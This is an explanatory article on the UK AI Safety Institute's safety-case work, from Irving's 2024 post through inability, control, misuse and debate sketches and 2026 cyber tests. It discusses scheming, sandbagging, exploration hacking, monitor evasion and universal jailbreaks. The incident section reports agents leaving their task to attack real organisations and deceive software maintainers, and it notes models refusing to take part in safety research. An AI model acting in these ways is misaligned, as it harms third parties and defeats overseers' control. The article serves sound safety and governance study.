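# "Safety cases at AISI": the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 post on structured safety arguments

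## What the post says and why AISI turned to safety cases

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades. In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant or a railway has to submit one to a regulator. On 23 August 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), announced that it would start working out what safety cases might look like for AI systems more advanced than any that then existed. It was mainly concerned about people losing control of such systems and about the systems acting with a high degree of autonomy.

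The announcement was a web post, *Safety cases at AISI*, which is dated 2024 in AISI's own list of its posts. Geoffrey Irving wrote it, according to the references in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). In 2018, Irving had co-written a proposal for making AI systems safer by having them debate each other. AISI changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the initials.

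### Safety cases before AI

Irving took his definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for contractors supplying the British armed forces. The standard's fourth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires the contractor to give the ministry "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that the system is safe for one application in one environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance that took effect a few weeks before Irving's post, repeats the definition. "Safe" here means, roughly, that the remaining risk is tolerable and that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The contractor must also match the argument to the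 size of the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are, so a new kind of AI would need a rather strong argument.

Other industries use safety cases in much the same way. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six of them in the UK (cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways). Typically the regulator sets a goal, the operator argues that it has met the goal, and independent assessors scrutinise the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, but accidents did a lot to spread it. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen held a public inquiry, and the government put some of his main recommendations into law through the offshore safety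 case regulations of 1992 (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). Cullen thought that a safety case should satisfy the operator itself first and the regulator second, but operators don't always treat it that way. An RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, lists its safety case among the causes. He says that the ministry had outsourced the work, which produced "a large amount of paper" while fuel could still reach pipes at 400 degrees.

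Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, name objectives, arguments, evidence and scope as the four parts of a safety case. They illustrate these parts with an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use.

- **Objectives** state what "safe enough" means. For the imaginary model, the chance of its causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths has to stay below one in ten million per year.
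- **Arguments** are claims that together imply the objective. Here the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause such an event, because it stays short of a list of capability "red lines".
- **Evidence** supports the claims: test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to find failures), the expert consultation behind the red lines, and a forecast of how far the model might improve after release.
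- **Scope** fixes the conditions under which all this holds. The example allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, among other things. Past that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The default assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer must show otherwise. Showing that it ran the best available tests isn't enough, because the developer must also explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their example would pass.

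### From capability tests to sketches

AISI was already testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and Irving presents safety cases as a complement to that work. In his view, the tests were enough for the time being because models in 2024 could not do the things that would lead to certain severe harms, such as humans irreversibly losing control. A developer could therefore use measurements of its model's capabilities to argue that it would not cause those harms. Irving doesn't name this kind of argument, but *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "inability argument" for it. The paper divides the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

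An inability argument works only until a model gains the dangerous capability. After that, the developer needs some other reason to think that no harm will follow. Irving says only that much more capable models may require different arguments and evidence. Writing two months later, Buhl and colleagues say more firmly that if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds and inability arguments will stop being the main ones. They also warn that a capable system might change its behaviour to pass a test, which would weaken the evidence just as the stakes rise.

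Irving gives a brief reason for using safety cases rather than, say, a longer list of compulsory tests. The field moves fast and developers approach safety in different ways, so each could build the argument that suits its own system and deployment. Buhl and colleagues discuss the trade-off at length. To write specific rules, a regulator has to know which precautions work, and with frontier AI hardly anyone does. Such rules would also date quickly, and developers know far more about their systems than the regulator does. But reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so a bad argument may get through, and outsiders can't easily scrutinise a long technical document that may not be fully public. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases, perhaps with specific rules for better-understood risks. Irving claims less for safety cases, calling them an important part of a developer's approach to safety,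 "but not the only" part.

In 2024, nobody could yet write a full safety case for the systems that worried AISI, because every approach to measuring or containing very capable models rested on open scientific or engineering questions. Writing one would have meant assuming the results of experiments nobody had run, or the existence of methods nobody had invented. Irving thought practice on weaker models would help, but only up to a point, because many of the details would be different.

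Irving therefore proposed safety case sketches. A sketch is a best guess at the argument and evidence for one particular safety method, with assumptions filling in whatever is unknown. Much of its value is in showing what evidence is missing. If the argument needs an experimental result that nobody has, researchers can run the experiment. Irving wanted to begin well before anyone needed a finished case, so that knowing what was missing could guide research and planning. He didn't expect the sketches of 2024 to inspire much confidence, but he did expect many of the lessons to carry over even if the safety methods changed. That expectation is the weakest step in his reasoning, since he gives no particular grounds for it and says that many details will differ for more capable models.

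### What developers had promised by 2024

Irving could point to two companies that had already written something like a safety case into their plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each level, and put the company's models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-4 might include models able to copy themselves and gather resources in the real world indefinitely. Anthropic thought it was too early to define the precautions for that level, but guessed that they would include enough progress in safety research to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not, on their own initiative, strategically undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive added that making this case would probably take a detailed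 and precise understanding of what goes on inside the model.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework set out deployment precautions at levels 0 to 3, with level 2 named "Safety case with red team validation". At that level, the company would use a safety case to decide how robust its safeguards had to be for the capability and deployment context, and would release the model only after showing that the safeguards were that robust.

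The two promises differ in scope. Anthropic's concerned the model's own conduct, while Google DeepMind's mainly concerned people misusing the model. Google DeepMind left AI systems that act against humans to a possible later version. Neither company specified what the argument would have to contain, and Google DeepMind had yet to decide which capabilities would require level 2. Irving still welcomed both promises, and his project amounts to an offer to help supply the missing details. Both companies have since revised their documents several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has reached version 3.4 (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has reached version 3.1.

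### What would count as evidence

Irving expects a safety case for AI to draw on very mixed evidence. Some would use experiments, conceptual arguments or mathematics to show why a safety method works. Some would be sociotechnical, meaning that it concerns people and institutions as well as the technology, such as where the developer will deploy the system, what harm could result and how the company organises itself. AISI later gave a good safety culture and properly trained staff as examples. The Ministry of Defence standard is a precedent for this mixture, since it requires contractors to supply diverse evidence so that a mistake in one item doesn't invalidate the whole argument.

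Irving also wants negative evidence, which comes from looking for trouble and not finding any. His main example is a red team that tries to break a safety measure and fails. This sort of evidence is easy to overrate. Suppose a reviewer thinks it a coin-flip whether a safeguard has a serious hole in it, and a red team then searches and comes back empty-handed. (The numbers here are only an illustration.) If the team was good enough to find such a hole nine times out of ten, the reviewer can work out the remaining risk like this:

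P(hole | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

That's a big drop from 50%. But if the team would have found the hole only one time in ten, the 0.1 becomes 0.9 and the answer is about 47%. The reviewer has learned almost nothing from this second team, even though both teams reported that they couldn't break it.

The team's motivation matters for the same reason. A skilled team that would rather not embarrass its client, or that is paid the same whatever the result, is a weak team for this purpose. The developer also has to argue for the nine-in-ten figure. Irving makes this point when he writes that trust in negative evidence requires positive arguments that the search was reliable. He applies it to searches for "countercases" too, which are arguments that the system is unsafe.

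What a developer needs to prove also depends on how it uses a tool. The post illustrates this with a diagram showing three versions of an argument that uses interpretability (methods for working out what is happening inside a model) to address misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Irving offers the three versions for intuition only, so what follows fills in some of the reasoning.

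In two of the versions, the developer uses interpretability only to check the model for misalignment, and relies on finding no sign of it. The weak point is the detector's accuracy, especially the chance that it misses something. A red team could test this, for instance by deliberately training models with hidden bad aims and checking whether the detector catches them. Without a red team, the developer could support the detector's accuracy with other evidence, perhaps a well-tested theory of how the model represents its aims.

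In the remaining version, the developer uses interpretability to *remove* misalignment. An accurate tool is no longer enough, because the developer also has to show that the bad aim is gone and hasn't just moved somewhere the tool can't detect it. Running the same tool again wouldn't show this. If the developer changed the model until the tool found no problem, we would expect a clean result whether or not the aim was still there. The developer therefore needs an independent check. So two companies could both say that their safety case rests on interpretability, yet need to give reviewers quite different evidence.

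### The research hub

AISI planned to share the work of writing sketches with others. Irving describes the institute as a hub that would research how to structure safety cases, and advise and bring together others working on the problem. It would also informally test the resulting sketches, using red-teaming to find their limits. AISI would publish sketches where possible, so that anyone could inspect and build on them. If a collaboration was too sensitive for that, it would arrange for people with different expertise to examine the work, and publish whatever components and lessons it could extract.

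AISI named three partners in the post. Apollo Research was to work on evaluations that use interpretability. Redwood Research was to work on AI control (safety measures meant to contain a model even if it tries to get round them) and related threats. The Centre for the Governance of AI was to work on the kinds of evidence a safety case might use. AISI had also begun work with two frontier AI companies and an organisation studying automated AI safety, but did not name them. It expected to add collaborations on "guaranteed safe" AI, an approach that aims for formal assurances, and was talking to specialists in system safety and forecasting. It was hiring machine-learning researchers first and planned to add sociotechnical expertise later.

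The Centre for the Governance of AI was the source of *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the paper with the four-part scheme. Its first author, Marie Buhl, was soon writing for AISI itself, and in February 2025 she and Irving were among the co-authors of *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

### Sketches and templates

Irving contrasts sketches with the older safety case template, which researchers had already applied to autonomous systems. A template is a general argument structure that a developer fills in for its own system. One might read, "this system cannot do X, because it failed tests A and B, and those tests are hard enough to be a fair guide". The developer supplies X, A and B. The same template can be used for many systems, but it doesn't establish whether the tests are a fair guide, which is usually what people disagree about.

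A sketch makes specific claims about a system. Irving's example is a safety case for AI control, in which a red team attacks the system that contains a model. The sketch has to specify where the model is running, which control mechanisms surround it, and what the red team may do, such as whether it may try one jailbreak (an input designed to get past a model's safeguards) after another, improving each time. A critic can then object that real attackers would not face the red team's limits, or that one of the mechanisms would fail in that particular setting. Vague arguments are harder to attack in this way, which Irving considers a flaw. But a sketch full of guesses applies to fewer systems, and the guesses may turn out wrong.

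He wanted both templates for breadth and sketches for depth. AISI's next post on the subject, in November 2024, introduced a template for arguing, as part of a safety case, that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

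## How an argument from inability works

The November 2024 template follows the simplest of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues had described: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to AI advisers. An inability argument has to hold even with all the system's safeguards switched off, while a control argument relies on them. Inability arguments are the least demanding for developers, who don't have to know anything about the model's aims or how well its filters work. Developers will probably still need some inability argument even after they move on to other kinds. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the post that accompanied the template, gives the example of a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse but must still argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

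The template comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024). Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four, including Irving, at AISI. The team chose cyberattacks because the near-term danger was fairly well established and researchers already had decent descriptions of how attacks happen. They also thought developers were already relying on inability arguments, often without spelling them out. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, sees low scores and releases it has in effect made such an argument. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the same process, in which developers work out how a system could cause harm and then design test tasks. It argues that regulation won't work well unless developers state the assumptions behind this process.

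### One branch from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), in which the writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. One branch of their template runs roughly like this:

1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks.
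3. It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. It can't raise such a person past set scores on two suites of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. It stays below those scores in every test set-up that matters for this kind of attacker.
6. In one such set-up it did score below them, and the testers had drawn out its full ability.

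The step from claim 1 to claim 2 is a *decomposition*, which splits a claim into parts. Cyberattacks are either conventional, using techniques people already understand, or novel. A decomposition needs a *side-claim* that the parts cover the whole, which here is true by definition. The side-claim is much harder to support one level up, where a full safety case would divide the model's total risk into cyber risk, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and so on. The developer would have to argue that the list omits nothing major and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues sketch that level but leave it out of scope.

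Nobody can list or test for attacks that don't exist yet, so the developer handles novel attacks by monitoring how people use the model and what attackers are doing generally, committing to revise the safety case if something new turns up, and keeping an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This half of the case allows that the model might make new attacks possible and relies on the developer to notice in time, so it isn't really about inability. Goemans and colleagues attach two *defeaters* to it, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The first is that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, especially with an open model, which its developer can't recall once people have copied it. The second is that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. They leave both problems to a fuller safety case.

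For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues list seven grades of attacker, from a non-technical novice to a state that might spend $1 billion on an operation, so there are many combinations. To reduce the work, they have the developer test at least the easiest of the unacceptable ones. If an AI model can't help a data analyst do what a junior hacker does, it's unlikely to help a skilled team do what a state does.

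That seems reasonable for a weak model, but it ranks skill on a single scale. A model could be bad at coaching beginners and still save experts a lot of time. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. Their measure of *uplift* (the extra ability a person gains from the model) covers the attacker's skill but not the number or scale of attacks. It also excludes attacks by a model acting alone, which they considered speculative in 2024.

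The technical non-expert in claim 3 is someone like a data analyst or an engineer who knows little or nothing about security. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience or is a less skilled hacker for hire. Either can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attack.

Testers can't have volunteers attack a real water company, so the developer moves from claim 3 to claim 4 by *substitution*, replacing a claim about real infrastructure with one about proxy tasks. These tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. They're easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. But the argument now depends on a side-claim that failure at these tasks implies failure at attacking real infrastructure. The developer can support that claim with expert opinion or with experiments on people of known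 skill. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, though, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

The developer then decides how to measure performance. In a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. In an automated test, the model works through the tasks as an agent, alone or with occasional hints from a person. A developer may need both, because an attacker who builds an agent around the model could get further than one who chats with it.

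Goemans and colleagues never put a number on "unacceptable" because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate such a figure reliably. Buhl and colleagues had used one chance in ten million per year in a hypothetical example published a few weeks earlier. But there's no accepted way to turn "solved 30% of the challenges" into a yearly probability of disaster, and a number would make the case look more rigorous than it was. The drawback is that two reviewers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough. Someone else has to set the acceptable level of risk, taking the model's benefits into account, before the developer starts writing the safety case.

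### A worked example

Suppose the two suites contain 40 challenges between them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With only a search engine, technical non-experts solve 6 challenges on average and apprentices solve 18, so the developer sets the threshold at 18. Non-experts who use the model solve 12. The model has doubled their score without making apprentices of them, and the claim holds:

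12 / 40 = 30%, against a threshold of 18 / 40 = 45%

Now suppose the participants had only a plain chat window and a tight limit on how long the model could work. A criminal could give the model proper tools and leave it running all night. If that were enough to solve just a quarter of the 28 challenges the group failed, the score would be:

12 + (0.25 × 28) = 19

The conclusion has flipped, although the model is the same and nobody has misreported anything.

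AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. A group that scored 12 would match the apprentices if better methods solved 6 of its 28 failures, or about one in five. A group that scored 16 would need only 2 of its 24, or one in twelve. The closer the score, the more it matters whether the tasks were representative, whether the threshold was in the right place and whether the model was holding back.

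Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. A rough attempt shows why that would be worth doing. The branch depends on at least six judgements: the developer must have chosen the right risk models, tasks, thresholds and test set-ups, recorded the results correctly, and drawn out the model's full ability. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, then:

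0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

The 74% is the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument. It isn't the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is flawed. But 74% is much less reassuring than any of the six judgements on its own.

### Showing that a model can't

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right approach. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so it depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show everything it can do.

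Goemans and colleagues divide poor elicitation into two kinds. In the first, which they call prosaic underelicitation, the testers don't try hard enough. How hard they should try depends on the attacker they are considering. Modest effort may be enough for a novice, but for a state the testers should use the best methods known, including fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and giving the model tools such as a web browser. They should continue until more effort stops improving the results. Even then, a state may have training data that the testers lack, and people who discover a better technique may keep it secret.

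The proposed remedy is to set thresholds low enough that a moderate improvement wouldn't be dangerous. More recent evidence suggests that developers should leave a wide margin. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability and even how fast the leading models appeared to be improving.

The other kind is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, perhaps to avoid shutdown. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models very unlikely to be capable of it, and considered it less relevant to a case about human misuse. Their main protection against it is fine-tuning on correct solutions, which should make it hard for a model to keep failing deliberately unless its abilities have suddenly leapt. The developer should therefore also check that each new model in a family improves roughly on trend. Fine-tuning may still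 fail to bring out an ability if the training examples show a method that doesn't suit the model, even if the model could use that ability in some other way.

### The strongest models of 2026

In May 2024, a cyber inability argument was easy to believe because the best models that AISI (2024) tested solved a little over half of a set of capture-the-flag challenges aimed at high-school students. In its November post, AISI asked organisations to try the template on real systems.

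OpenAI's cyber ratings work as an informal inability argument about real models, although they aren't a written safety case. They also show a developer giving up that argument. OpenAI's safety framework reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, which amounted to a claim that they couldn't do these things. It then wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. That admission defeats an inability argument because the developer has the burden of proof. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating.

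AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, supports that rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, and AISI's hardest test of this type so far. In earlier versions, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network had been through a security design review, and that the aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

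| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. But that's the right way to test for an inability argument, because the argument is supposed to hold without any safeguards.

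Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. So the test doesn't show that either model could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of their ability.

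The technical non-expert in the 2024 template has $1,000 and several weeks. At the median cost, $1,000 would pay for five complete GPT-6.2 Astra runs, which would require no skill from the person paying. Zero Energy isn't a power grid, and nobody has shown that a data analyst with an unprotected copy of Astra could break into a power grid. But a developer would have to argue that the analyst couldn't, and it's hard to see what evidence would now support that claim.

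A developer could perhaps still make the narrower claim that GPT-6 Astra can't defeat the best defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports average success of 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion tasks, about the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's attacks also didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. (AISI and Irregular may well mean different things by "hardened", which is a problem for any threshold that uses the word.) The narrower claim wouldn't make the template work, because the template relies on a model's failure at easy attacks to show that it will probably fail at hard ones, and that inference doesn't hold in reverse. Irregular itself concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

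GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case. Thesis9 reports that it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but that AISI notes it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. It also averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks. A developer who cited only the Zero Energy failures would make the mistake in the worked example.

Developers of weaker models can still argue from inability, though perhaps not for long. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models will reach Astra's level sometime in 2027. Their developers will be in a worse position than OpenAI because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

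### When the test itself is dangerous

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to let it try, often with its safeguards off. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents left their assigned task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the people running a public software project into accepting harmful code, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

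AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, so the agents hadn't broken out of the test environment. AISI admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, but agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

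AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designed them. By then it could resume most of its testing.

These precautions may make inability harder to prove. Internet access was part of the effort to show what the models could do, but AISI kept it off when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November. The restriction hardly matters if a model succeeds anyway, but if it fails, a critic can fairly object that a real attacker would have been online.

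## AISI's sketches for more capable systems

Irving's 2024 post for AISI lists five questions on which researchers disagreed widely. He saw the disagreement as a reason to start sketching safety cases immediately.

Two open questions were whether capable models would try to get round the measures meant to control them, and whether people could go on supervising models that outperform them. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, might make such supervision possible, but the available tests only approximate the real situation. Researchers also disagreed about whether mathematical proofs of safety are practical. Some advocates think them necessary, but most frontier developers don't use them. Progress might also stall before models became dangerous, which would make this work unnecessary. Irving said nobody knew whether that would happen, so someone should prepare for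 both outcomes. He was also unsure how much formal structure a safety case for AI should have.

Later papers address the first three questions. A November 2024 sketch covers models that try to subvert safety measures, and a May 2025 sketch covers oversight and proof. None of the sketches examines whether progress will stall, and the cyber results of 2026 have made the possibility of a stall a poor reason to wait. The papers all break down their claims much as the cyber template does, but they don't test whether this structure works better than other formats.

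### Models that hide their aims

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, one of AISI's partners, and one worked at AISI. They split the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes a catastrophe, if it does)

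A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model can't scheme. The developer can also argue that the last factor is small, either because the model is too weak to do much harm or because control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for a safety case to depend on the middle factor, so they used evidence that the model has good aims only to support the other arguments.

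Their worked example concerns an AI agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The top claim is that deploying it for a year poses no unacceptable risk. The danger they examine is that the agent tampers with a set of invoices, so that a model trained on them later sends a customer's money to a wallet the agent controls. The imaginary developer finds that the agent can reason about scheming. Told to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. Both inability arguments therefore fail, and the case has to rely on control. Automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, and the agent bungles half of the attacks that get through:

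0.01 + (0.99 × 0.005) = 1.495% undetected

1.495% × 0.5 ≈ 0.75% successful

The developer accepts 0.75%. To defend that figure, it needs evidence that its red team attacks as skilfully as a real schemer would, that the monitoring works as well in use as in testing, and that the company will shut the agent down once it catches an attack.

The comparison with a real schemer is the weakest part of the argument. Part of the monitoring uses the model's internal activity, and the red team isn't allowed to train the agent to evade that part, because Balesni and colleagues thought no defence could withstand such training. They rely instead on separate tests suggesting that the agent couldn't learn to evade it, and they say that nobody had yet validated such detectors in the way the example requires. The supporting evidence also has a flaw. The developer gives the agent 1,000 tempting fake opportunities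 to misbehave, and it acts safely in 99.9% of them, which leaves about one unsafe action that a reviewer would surely want explained.

A separate 2025 sketch describes how a developer could argue that control measures make a possibly misaligned system safe to deploy. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

AISI has since tested whether models try to subvert safety work, with mixed results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to take part. But in September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Overstepping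 instructions isn't scheming unless the model is also hiding a goal. Still, a developer could now hardly dismiss the middle factor as negligible without testing for it.

### Safeguards against misuse

Once a model can help people do serious harm, its developer may still be able to argue that safeguards keep the help out of reach. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such a case with co-authors from AISI. Their top claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards on, doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

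- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The developer's tests and response rules keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The tests measure time. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and members of a red team try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how long each person takes and adds a penalty for the accounts that a real user would have lost to bans. Experts then estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The annual risk is:

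R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage from a success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of time novices spend. The developer calculates R with the assistant and without it, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards enter the formula as delay. If a task would take a novice three months with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another nine months, the novice needs a year to get equally far.

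Suppose ten novices make an attempt each year, half of them for three months and half for twelve. (These figures are invented.)

| | Success after 3 months | Success after 12 months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.600 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.105 |

The protected assistant adds 0.05 successes a year, while the unprotected one adds 0.545. Multiplying these rates by the damage per success gives the added damage per year, which can be compared with the threshold.

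This is a more useful result than "the red team needed nine months", but most of the inputs are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the assistant affects the risk only through time. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, so the case doesn't cover skilled groups.

Safeguards can also fail after release, so the red team keeps working and the developer promises to fix a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with every kind of request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a fix within a month would come in time. The scenario is realistic, since AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems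 in February 2026.

The one-month grace period is probably the weakest part of the case, because it only makes sense for harms that take a novice a long time to cause. Clymer and colleagues say they have no answer for faster ones. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's hardest test network in less than a day, so a developer couldn't safely reuse this part of the argument for cyberattacks.

### Training a model to be honest through debate

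*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a system able to do great harm won't choose to do it. Control measures and safeguards, by contrast, don't change the model's aims. All four authors worked at AISI. The paper was the first detailed sketch of this kind, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training rather than test results.

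In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. The debaters narrow their dispute as they go so that the judge has little to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI programmer defends a large code change. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the company is running, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

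Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI research agent inside an AI company. The agent is slightly better than people at the work and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking data or putting false claims in a paper. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. (A second copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and would need a similar argument of its own.) The top claim is that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting, and it rests on four others:

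1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate, it can't do unacceptable harm.

"Honest" in this sketch just means giving correct answers.

Training might not find the best play, because it could get stuck on a mediocre strategy that small changes don't improve. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence against this, from much simpler games that an algorithm can solve quickly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. Much of the theory has been about which answers a judge could in principle certify, and a developer can't infer from that whether a model will learn to produce them.

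Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking. A model learns from what it tries, so it can keep a habit by never trying the alternative. A debater might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument to keep it hidden, and training can't reward an argument the debater never makes. The developer needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards this way. One idea is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further and see whether the frozen debater starts losing. But nobody knew how to get a reliable guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.

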